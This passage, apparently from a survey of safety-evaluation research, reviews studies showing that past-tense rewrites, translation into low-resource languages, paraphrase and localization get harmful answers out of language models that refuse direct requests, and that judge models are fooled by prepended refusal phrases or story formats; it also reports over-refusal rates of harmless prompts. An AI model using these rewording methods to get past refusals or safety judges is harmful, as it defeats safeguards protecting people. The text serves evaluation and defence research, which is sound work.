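No form was worse than the original for all five models. The Chinese form raised GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate but roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Averaged over the five models, the original had an unsafe rate of 12.4%, almost the same as Chinese (12.5%) and higher than the other three forms.

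Zhou and colleagues checked each change with McNemar's test, which counts only the seeds whose result changed. If a form has no effect, about as many seeds should become unsafe as become safe. For GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, 24 seeds became unsafe and 2 became safe, a split that would be very unlikely by chance. They ran 20 such tests, one for each model and new form, and used Holm's correction to limit false alarms from running so many. Six results remained significant, and only the one for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese was an increase in unsafe results.

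The other 14 results are weak evidence that form doesn't matter, because the tests could easily have missed moderate effects. Half had 26 or fewer changed seeds, and a typical test could reliably detect only a split of about 78 to 22 or more extreme.

Yet testing only the original form missed unsafe answers to between 5.4% and 13.0% of seeds. The union, meaning the share of seeds that got an unsafe answer in at least one form, was 1.3 to 2.2 times the original rate. Because different seeds failed in different forms, it also exceeded the rate for the worst single form, by 3.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 12.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% of seeds were safe in the original form but unsafe in another, even though every new form had a lower unsafe rate than the original. A tester who looked only at the per-form rates would have judged the original to be the most demanding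 test.

Its results also show why refusal and safety need to be measured separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests and 58.6% of the Chinese ones, yet its unsafe rate also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. Many of its Chinese answers must have neither refused nor given usable harmful content. The fall is weak evidence that the model is safer in Chinese, because Zhou and colleagues cut off every answer at 256 tokens, which may have removed the harmful part of some long answers.

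### Other explanations for the missed failures

Changes in meaning can't explain much of the gap. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the versions that the judge rated as preserving intent, the union rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change. However, the same judge rated intent and scored the answers, so an error in interpreting a request could affect both.

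Another possibility is that the model's answers vary from run to run. Five attempts give more chances to fail than one, whatever the form. Zhou and colleagues therefore sent the original request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 and counted how many seeds became newly unsafe. This matches the number of attempts behind the union rate, which uses one attempt in each of five forms. The repeats exposed none of the 370 seeds in either model (95% interval 0 to 1.0%), while the five forms exposed 9.2% and 6.2%.

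That is good evidence for those two models under the conditions of the test. The control did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. It also repeated only the original wording, so it could have missed variation in the other forms. It ran at temperature zero, where a model chooses its most likely next token, which keeps random variation low. Most of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers still differed in wording, but the judge's labels stayed the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing a prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts when the random seed and temperature varied, and it recommends at least three samples for each prompt. At the higher temperatures people usually use, random variation would add to the failures that a change of form exposes, so a test at temperature zero probably underestimates the union rate.

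Zhou and colleagues also argue against random variation. If failures in the five forms were independent, the union rates would have been 26% to 58%, well above the 12% to 28% they observed. This shows that many seeds fail in several forms. It doesn't rule out random changes confined to a few borderline seeds, so the repeated runs are the stronger evidence.

The effect is also not specific to harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues put the 250 safe prompts in XSTest through the same process and counted those that a model answered in the original form and refused in some other form:

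| Model | Harmful seeds newly answered unsafely | Harmless seeds newly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2% | 18.0% |

This suggests that refusals are unstable in both directions, and that canonical testing underestimates over-refusal as well as unsafe compliance. The harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics, so the two columns aren't closely comparable. A larger set of harmless rewordings would help. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes one with 2,000 seed prompts and five paraphrases of each, designed to find false refusals among near-equivalent prompts.

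### How many forms are enough

For each model, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of the five-form union that a smaller number of forms would find, averaging over every possible choice of forms:

| Number of forms | Share of the five-form union found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 100% |

The figure for one form, averaged over all five forms, ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the rates above, the original English form found 44% of the union for GPT-4o and 75% for DeepSeek-V3.

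Zhou and colleagues' data don't support a general rule that three forms are enough. The researchers partly acknowledge this, though they suggest a budget of roughly three. The last row is 100% by construction, because the calculation counts only the failures that these five forms found. A sixth form could find more, which would lower every percentage in the table. The researchers also chose the five forms themselves, so the percentages don't extend to forms in general.

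The paraphrase, the Chinese version and the mixed version were also similar because they all came from the same machine-translation system. Like paraphrases written by a single language model, they probably expose many of the same seeds, which makes a few forms look more adequate than they are. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect questions, which on their own exposed between 1.1% and 4.6% of seeds in the three models for which Zhou and colleagues report the figure. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the tested models, which may have affected its own result.

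The study is also limited to five models, all released in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may have larger or smaller gaps. It covers only English, Chinese and mixtures of the two, in conversations with a single request. Its main result is that a model can be safe in the original form and unsafe in another. This is well supported, since a few clear cases are enough to show it, but the sizes of the gaps apply only to the models and forms tested.

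### When the judge depends on the form

Every rate so far depends on the judge labeling answers correctly. That is risky when the form of the request changes, because the form of the answer usually changes too. A Chinese request gets a Chinese answer, and an indirect question may get an answer full of caveats. If the judge makes more mistakes on those answers, its errors will look like a change in the model's behavior.

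Judge error could account for part of the new exposure in the study by Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4o re-scored 250 of the answers and agreed with Claude on whether the answer was unsafe in 95.2% of cases. Claude had labelled 21 answers unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 19, so GPT-4o must have considered 7 of Claude's 21 safe, or 2.8% of the sample. If GPT-4o was always right and Claude's errors always fell on different seeds, four extra forms could add about 11 points to the union, nearly as much as the largest new exposure. Both assumptions are extreme. A human annotator agreed with Claude much more closely than GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.86 against 0.67 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Judge error therefore probably explains only some of the effect, but the repeated runs can't show how much, because a judge may make the same mistake each time it reads a similar answer.

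Stronger evidence that judges depend on form comes from experiments that keep the harmful content of an answer fixed and change what surrounds it. Many of these experiments test guard models, which are classifiers that developers use to screen requests and answers and that researchers use as judges. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added three stock refusal phrases, one at a time, to the start of harmful answers. As a control, they did the same with three phrases that did not express refusal. At least one refusal phrase changed WildGuard-7B's label from harmful to harmless on 37.72% of the harmful answers, compared with 0.71% for the control phrases.

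The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "harmless". A classifier can do well on such data by treating the words of a refusal as proof of safety. Two guards whose data contained a wider variety of safe answers had failure rates of about 5%, close to their rates for the control phrases. Guards whose training data are not public also reacted to the phrases, some strongly.

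Models sometimes open with a refusal and then help anyway. If a judge counts these responses as safe, a rewording that makes them more common will have a lower measured unsafe rate, even if the model gives just as much harmful help.

The weakness varies widely between judges. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 600 answers from public jailbreak data. A refusal placed before unchanged harmful text made GPT-4o-mini reverse 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" labels, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.4%. When GPT-4o-mini read the same answer repeatedly without the added text, its label varied for only 0.5% of answers. Llama Guard 4 was more sensitive to a claim that the material was for a university course, which reversed 12.3% of its correct labels. The recent guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b hardly reacted to any of the changes.

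The judge's instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only usable harmful content, its figure fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. Changing the judge's prompt between two forms of a request, or between two versions of a model, could therefore produce a difference in results that neither the form nor the model version caused.

Guards can also score equivalent answers differently even when nobody has added anything misleading. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) describe two short refusals with the same meaning. A guard scored one 0.98 for safety and the other 0.41, which counts as unsafe. They then paraphrased a larger set of answers and tested six guards. At least one paraphrase changed the label for less than 1% of the answers each guard had first rated confidently safe, but for 36% to 75% of those rated confidently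 unsafe. A small language model wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some may have altered the meaning, which is also a risk when rewording requests. The results still suggest that a guard that makes few errors on ordinary refusals may label harmful answers unreliably.

An answer's format also affects how judges label it. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that the share of harmful answers missed by HarmBench's judge rose 24 percentage points when the answers were rewritten as stories, while human labels barely changed. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of every judge tested.

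A short calculation shows what this could do to a comparison between forms. If the true unsafe rate is p, and a judge catches a share s of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share q of safe ones, the reported rate is:

reported rate = s × p + q × (1 − p)

Suppose the model gives unsafe answers to 10% of requests in both plain prose and stories, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in each. If the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers in prose, the measured rate is 9.5% + 0.9% = 10.4%. If it catches 71% in stories, the measured rate is 7.1% + 0.9% = 8.0%, almost a quarter lower than in prose even though the true rate is the same.

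Chinese data show the same problem at a larger scale. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 37,660 answers from four models, including Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to 538 base prompts and 8,877 altered versions of them. They then compared seven automatic judges with reference labels that experts had partly checked. All seven judges missed more unsafe answers when the prompts used acrostics, which spread a message over the first characters of successive lines or phrases. Many of the alterations are deliberate attempts to hide intent, so they go beyond ordinary form shifts. But the results show that taking a vote among several judges may not help, because the judges can all fail on the same form.

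If testers know s and q for a form, they can rearrange the formula to get the true rate, p = (reported rate − q) / (s − q). Estimating s and q requires human labels for answers in that form, including answers that the judge called safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concluded that judges perform little better than chance under attack, but its labellers saw only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful. Those answers are much harder to judge than the usual mix, and they can't show how many unsafe answers that judge missed.

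Zhou and colleagues had a person label 185 answers in their five-form study without seeing the judge's labels. The person's agreement with the judge on unsafe answers, again measured by kappa, was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in the mixed versions. This makes it unlikely that the judge was badly wrong in Chinese, though the Chinese and mixed figures each rest on only 55 answers. The researchers did not report separate figures for the paraphrases or the indirect questions.

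## Rewording and the past tense

Rewording a request often makes little difference to whether a model answers it. In the five-form study by Zhou and colleagues, machine-made paraphrases did not raise any model's unsafe rate by much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a much larger effect in 2024 when they turned harmful requests into questions about the past. The same change would turn the harmless request "Write a recipe for rye bread" into "How did people bake rye bread?"

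### The 2024 experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each of the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors as a past-tense question, which they then sent to the model under test. They made up to twenty attempts per request, with a new rewrite each time. Both models ran at temperature 1, so the rewrites and the answers varied. The main figures give the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer on at least one attempt.

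GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a rule-based program each judged the answers. The table uses GPT-4's labels except where a heading names another judge.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
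| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

Mazeika and colleagues trained the model R2D2 to resist an automated attack, but that training gave it no visible protection against a change of tense. Similarly, GPT-4o resisted an older attack far better than its predecessor GPT-3.5 Turbo but did worse on past-tense questions. The older attack, which appends an optimized string of characters to the request, got unsafe answers to 47% of requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% from GPT-4o. By the same judge's labels, the rates for past-tense questions were 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o.

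Llama-3 8B has the lowest past-tense rate, but its system prompt included an instruction to avoid harmful content. The other models ran with their default prompts, so its rate isn't comparable with theirs.

GPT-4o's 1% rate of unsafe answers to direct requests is most fairly compared with its 57% rate after a single past-tense version of each request, because both figures come from one attempt per request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't report a run that repeated the direct requests twenty times, but repetition alone probably couldn't explain the result. Even if every direct request had an independent 1% chance of an unsafe answer on each try, only about 18% of them would get one in twenty tries.

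GPT-4o gave no unsafe answer to 12 of the 100 requests, even after twenty past-tense versions of each. If every version had an independent 57% chance of getting an unsafe answer, twenty attempts would have succeeded on practically every request. The later attempts therefore added less than independence would predict, because GPT-4o resisted the rewording much better on some requests than on others.

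### Judges, topics and useless answers

GPT-4o's past-tense rate was 88% according to GPT-4, 73% according to the rule-based program and 65% according to Llama-3 70B. The instructions to Llama-3 explain some of the gap, because they counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave specific details of what the original request asked for. The rule-based program looks for stock refusal phrases, so it can mistake an unusually worded refusal for compliance. It labelled 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers to direct requests as unsafe, while the other two judges labelled 1%. All three judges found a large increase for every model, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

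Success also varied by topic. For most models, past-tense questions succeeded almost every time on malware and hacking, economic harm, fraud and government decisions. They succeeded less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more conspicuous words, which are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. They also noticed that the method worked less well for very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, than for requests that general knowledge could answer.

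An answer that a judge calls unsafe may still be of little use to a wrongdoer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer, might respond to what is in effect a request for a harmful article with only general advice on how people write such articles. They therefore think the o1 models failed about as often as the others, but that their answers were less useful to a wrongdoer. OpenAI also screened requests to o1 with a separate filter, which, like the models, was sensitive to the form of the request, blocking 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones.

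### Training on the past tense

Refusal training can teach a model to refuse past-tense requests if the training examples include them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 JBB requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. Every run used the same 394 refusals, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed. That number works out to about 19,300 when refusals made up 2% of the mix and about 900 when they made up 30%.

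| Share of refusals in the mix | Unsafe, direct request | Unsafe, past tense (up to 20 attempts) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The 5% mix removed every past-tense failure that GPT-4 could detect, but the model then refused 22 of 100 borderline harmless requests. The 2% mix left about a third of the failures and added only three wrongful refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that its rates of past-tense failure (24%) and wrongful refusal (6%) are both lower than those of Llama-3 8B (27% and 19%). They expect more data to improve the trade-off further.

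These rates are imprecise. With 50 test requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and the 2% for the 10% mix represents a single request. The row for the original model seems to come from all 100 requests, because the rule-based judge gave it rates of 5% and 73%, which are impossible with 50 requests.

The test used new requests in the same tense as the training examples, and the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the past-tense questions for both. The test was therefore an internal validation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not report results for the repaired models on future-tense questions, slang or any other third form. The experiment therefore does not show whether the model learned to respond to intent or learned to refuse in two forms where it previously refused in one.

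The over-refusal test has a similar gap, because its 100 harmless requests were not rewritten as questions about the past. A model that refused every question about how people used to do something would have had a perfect past-tense safety score, and the over-refusal column would not have shown that it also refused harmless questions about history.

### Later models

Later models still show the effect. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models of late 2025. They wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, including local kinds of fraud, homemade guns and tampering with electricity meters, and put each into the present, past and future tenses. Part of the study used Hausa, but the results below are for English.

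| Model | Unsafe, present | Unsafe, past | Unsafe, future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

The past tense raised the unsafe rate by 18 to 45 percentage points. The present-tense rates are much higher than in the 2024 study, probably because the requests differ. Some of these requests concerned exam cheating and tax evasion, which models may treat as less serious than the JBB topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human experts in 234 of 270 cases. In 26 of the 36 disagreements it had missed an unsafe answer, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

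The future tense raised the unsafe rate in the 2024 study, which allowed up to twenty attempts per request, but lowered it or left it almost unchanged in the later study. The extra attempts could account for some of the difference. In 2024, future questions were less effective than past ones for all ten models by GPT-4's labels, but more effective for R2D2 by the other two judges' labels. It is unclear exactly how Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced their future questions, because their appendix prints the past-tense instructions under the future-tense heading. This is probably a copying error, since the past and future results differ so much.

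In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) sent one past-tense version of each JBB request to eleven models. The unsafe rates included 56% for GPT-5, 65% for o3 and 52% for GPT-4o. Their judge counted as unsafe any information that someone could plausibly misuse, and they gave no rate for direct requests, so these figures don't measure how much the past tense contributed. Neither study covers a model released in 2026.

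### Tense and apparent purpose

Putting a request in the past tense may change what the person seems to want, but there is a good case for treating it as only a change of form. Someone who wants to do a thing can learn it from a detailed enough account of how others did it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave the two language-model judges the original request along with each answer, so the judges should have counted a general paragraph of history as safe.

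On the other reading, a question about the past is evidence of a different purpose. Historians, novelists and curious readers all ask how people did terrible things, and a sensible person would take this into account when answering. Models appear to do the same. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw in summaries of o1's reasoning that the model acknowledged a question might be harmful, then often answered it because it was historical. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate the motive behind a past-tense question about extortion, it chose the most innocent score and cited "an academic or educational interest".

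The 2024 rewriting also changed more than the tense. It turned commands into questions and replaced the user with people in general. A request for a finished product, such as a post to publish, became a question about how people had produced such things. That is a different request, as were Jordan's rewrites, which models almost always answered.

Future-tense questions help separate these changes because they also switch from a command to a question about other people. They raised GPT-4o's rate from 1% to 61%, so much of the past-tense effect may have little to do with the past. Said and Sani provide evidence that the past tense also contributes. Their present-tense prompts included general how-to questions, so changing the tense altered less about the request. Their past-tense prompts named a period, such as five years ago, and so did their future-tense prompts, but only the past tense raised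 the rate. Mentioning another time therefore isn't enough to explain the increase. However, nobody knows how people will commit fraud in ten years, so answers about the future may contain less that a judge could call usable.

The apparent purpose of a question about the past gives a model a reason to answer it, but not to include working instructions, which a historian usually doesn't need. If an answer gives usable help with the original request, the fix has failed whichever reading is right. Researchers building a test set should apply the working test of sameness to each past-tense version, as they would to any other rewrite.

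### Smaller changes of wording

SORRY-Bench (Xie and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of changes, with twenty variations of each harmful request in addition to the original. Six change the style, for example through slang, misspellings or technical vocabulary. Five add an attempt at persuasion, four encode the text and five translate it. One of the style changes turns a command into a question, which is the control that the past-tense study lacked. The persuasion and encoding variations are not form shifts, because persuasion gives the model a new reason to comply and encoding also tests whether the model can decode the text.

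A benchmark that uses each variation once shows which variations weaken refusals, but not how secure any particular refusal is. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) started with about 65 requests for harmful computing material that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused, and reworded each one 25 times. The rewordings gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail, added limits, or made the request hypothetical or more abstract. Heverin then sorted the answers by hand into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

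| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings refused | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Requests answered at least partly, at least once | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Rewordings answered: ransom notes and similar text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Rewordings answered: code that records keystrokes | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Rewordings answered: other malware code | 0% | 0% |

More than a quarter of the requests succeeded with at least one rewording, although a tester who reported only the first row would call both models robust. Most requests never succeeded, and those that did succeeded about four times each on average. If every rewording had the same independent chance of success, 25 of them would have succeeded at least once for about 67% of the requests with GPT-4o and 74% with GPT-4.1. A tester with a limited budget could therefore learn more from rewording many different requests a few times than from rewording a few requests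 many times.

In Heverin's study, the kind of rewording had only a small effect on the outcome, and the kind of material requested had a much larger one. Models never complied with requests for malware code, but in the past-tense study, malware and hacking was one of the categories where models failed most. A likely explanation is that the past-tense questions were requests for an account of how people attacked a system, which the judge accepted as harmful help, while Heverin's rewordings were still requests for the code. This isn't certain, because the two studies also used different requests and standards of harm.

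Heverin describes the work as exploratory, and its figures for single requests should be interpreted cautiously. Some rewordings change the request by asking for a high-level or non-operational description, and a harmless general answer to one of these could count as partial compliance. However, most of the failures were full compliance. For GPT-4o, 3.4% of all runs ended in full compliance and 1.0% in partial compliance. The study also did not send the original wording to the model 25 times as a control, so some of the failures may come from random variation.

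### Harmless requests reworded

Refusals of harmless requests also depend on wording. ParaGuard, a dataset from *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, contains five harmless paraphrases of each seed prompt. The seeds come from three public collections of prompts that sound riskier than they are. The paraphrases change the vocabulary or formality, soften or harden key words, or rewrite the sentence.

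Software kept only paraphrases that were similar to the seed in meaning but worded differently enough from it. They also needed a middling risk score, so that the prompts would look neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. These checks are loose, so a paraphrase that replaces a key word with a harsher one can pass the similarity test even though the request is slightly more harmful.

The two Llama 2 models, from 2023, refused 59% and 62% of the prompts. Seven others, including GPT-4o mini, o3 and Qwen 3 8B, refused between 2% and 8%. These rates alone can't show inconsistency. The 874 refusals by o3 could mean that it refused every version of about 146 requests, which would be consistent, or that it refused only one version of each of 874 requests.

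To measure inconsistency, the study compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. Each refused prompt gets a score that combines differences in word representations, in the model's token probabilities and in how predictable the whole prompt is to the model. The "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%.

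That contrast is striking but hard to interpret. The five accepted prompts can come from anywhere in the set, so they may be entirely different requests. The score also rises as the refused and accepted prompts become less alike to the model. Two nearly identical prompts, one refused and one answered, would be the clearest contradiction but could receive a low score.

A simpler figure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which a model answers some versions and refuses others. This would be easy to calculate from ParaGuard's groups, but the study doesn't report it. The closest available figure is the share of harmless prompts newly refused in Zhou and colleagues' smaller test.

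## Other languages, especially low-resource ones

A good translation changes the words of a request but keeps its intent. Researchers worry most about translation into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. A model may learn enough Zulu in pretraining to answer a harmful request, but its safety training may include hardly any refusals in Zulu.

### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

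In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. They translated the answers back into English and labelled each one by hand as unsafe, refused or unclear (nonsense, or neither help nor a refusal). The last column below leaves out the unclear answers.

| Language | Unsafe | Refused | Unclear | Unsafe share of clear answers |
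|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 75.6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 48.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86.2% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14.1% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% | 2.7% |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the union rate for four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). It isn't directly comparable with the 1% rate for English, which comes from a single attempt. The fairer comparison is with the study's other two groups of four languages, whose union rates were 22% (mid-resource) and 11% (high-resource).

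Yong and colleagues found that 79% of requests failed in at least one of the four low-resource languages, only slightly below the 84% expected if failures in each language had been independent. Different requests therefore tended to fail in different languages, much more than they did across the five forms that Zhou and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that luck partly determined whether GPT-4 understood a particular translation.

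The unclear answers support this explanation. GPT-4 often translated a request into English or named its language instead of acting on it. Sometimes it misread the request, for example by taking a computer script for the script of a play. It refused fewer than one in twenty Hmong requests, so its unsafe rate was lower in Hmong than in Zulu because of poor comprehension, not better refusals.

For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and tested ChatGPT and the same version of GPT-4.

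| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Union over the nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 27.3% |

Unsafe answers were more common in languages with fewer resources, but each group had only three languages, so one language could change the average a lot. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers was 28.3% in Bengali. Its average in the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, works out to 8.3%, which is lower than the medium-resource average.

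The two studies' results are similar where they overlap. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 13.3% of Yong and colleagues' Bengali requests and 12.7% of Deng and colleagues', even though the requests differed and only Deng and colleagues used human translators. Machine translation therefore probably wasn't the main cause of the Bengali failures.

Researchers disagree about what counts as low-resource. Deng and colleagues put Bengali in the low group and Arabic in the medium group, while Yong and colleagues put Bengali in the medium group and Arabic in the high group. A claim about "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless the reader knows which languages the researchers tested.

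Safety training can transfer across languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that DPO on English examples alone made several multilingual models produce less toxic text in other languages. This is consistent with the GPT-4 results because the study measured toxicity, not refusal of harmful requests, and covered only high- and mid-resource languages, since its toxicity scorer did not support others. The study also found that transfer to a language could be predicted from how well a model matched English sentences to their translations in that language. If the same holds for refusals, they should transfer worst to the languages in which a model is weakest.

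### Newer models in up to 60 languages

GPT-4 and ChatGPT are now old models, and Yong and colleagues tested only a dozen languages. Neuwinger and colleagues ran a much larger test, which required translating harmful requests into 60 languages. Hiring native speakers to do this is slow and expensive, and safety-trained models often refuse.

They solved this by translating a template. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled blanks. To use a harmless example, a request might become "How do I return a coat to [shop]?" The model then translates the template, which no longer contains anything alarming, and fills the blanks in the new language. Each seed request gets one main template and two paraphrases per language, with up to five sets of fillings for each. Harmless fillings produce the harmless twins described earlier. Other language models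 check the template, the translation and the finished prompt.

The resulting dataset, MSafeTemp, has two test sets. One comes from 200 HarmBench requests and covers 60 languages, and the other comes from 500 WildGuard prompts and covers 44. The table compares unsafe compliance on the original English requests with the average across their translations. Apertus is a Swiss family of open models.

| Model | HarmBench: English / translated | WildGuard: English / translated | Over-refusal: HarmBench / WildGuard |
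|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% / 13.7% | 2.8% / 10.7% | 4.6% / 6.1% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% / 13.0% | 3.2% / 14.2% | 5.3% / 7.5% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% / 10.1% | 4.3% / 10.5% | 10.2% / 12.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% / 4.2% | 0.8% / 3.2% | 3.2% / 7.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% / 5.3% | 6.7% / 5.6% | 7.7% / 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 3.5% / 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 0.5% | 31.8% / 45.1% |

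Models' safety in English did not predict their safety in other languages. Olmo looked perfectly safe on the English HarmBench requests but had the highest rate of unsafe responses when that set was translated. Llama was the least safe in English. Gemma became safer after translation on one set of requests and less safe on the other, so whether translation makes a model more or less safe can depend on the requests. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus had higher rates of unsafe responses to translated requests than the 8-billion-parameter version.

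Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS gave almost no unsafe answers across dozens of languages. GPT-OSS did so partly by refusing often, including about a third of the harmless counterparts to HarmBench prompts and nearly half of the harmless WildGuard counterparts. Qwen3.5 refused only 3.5% of the harmless HarmBench counterparts, which shows that a model can give few unsafe answers in many languages without often refusing harmless requests. Qwen3.5 did worse on the harmless WildGuard counterparts, refusing 17.0% of them.

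The translated requests differ from the English originals in their specific terms as well as their language, so English requests built from the same templates, which the pipeline also produces, are a better control. The English HarmBench figures come from only 200 requests, so Olmo's 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain a rise to 13.7%.

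The judge was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, from the same developer as one of the tested models. When two judges from another family scored 5,000 of the answers, the direction of the main results did not change. Safety experts covering eleven of the languages made 600 judgments of the prompts and rated them 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They rejected many of the "harmless" labels, often because they thought a softened or fictional version was still harmful.

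An average over dozens of languages can also hide very bad results in a few. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested models in twelve European languages. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the requests in English, 2.3% in Polish, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. The 70-billion-parameter version stayed below 8% in every language. Language models generated the requests separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves.

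### Translated and localized requests

A translated request usually keeps the people, places and organizations of the English original. If the original is about returning a coat to Macy's, the Swahili translation is too, though a shopper in Nairobi would name a local shop. Localization translates the request and also replaces such names with local ones.

The distinction between translation and localization matters for harmful requests because a model may refuse only when it recognizes what a name refers to. It may recognize an internationally famous extremist group as dangerous but not recognize a small local one at all. Translation mainly tests whether refusals carry over to another language, while localization also tests the model's knowledge of the place where people speak it.

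Neuwinger and colleagues generated a "cultural card" for each language, listing locally relevant groups, events and institutions, and used it to replace terms in the translated requests with local ones where they fitted. In a paired comparison, localizing the requests lowered the unsafe rate for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuard. Apertus-8B's rate on HarmBench rose instead, from 10.1% to 12.2%.

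The two kinds of request exposed different failures. With the wording held fixed, local and generic terms caused unsafe answers about equally often, but only 40–45% of the behaviours that failed with either kind failed with both. About 45% of the rest failed only with local terms, so a tester who used only translated requests would have missed roughly a quarter of the behaviours that failed.

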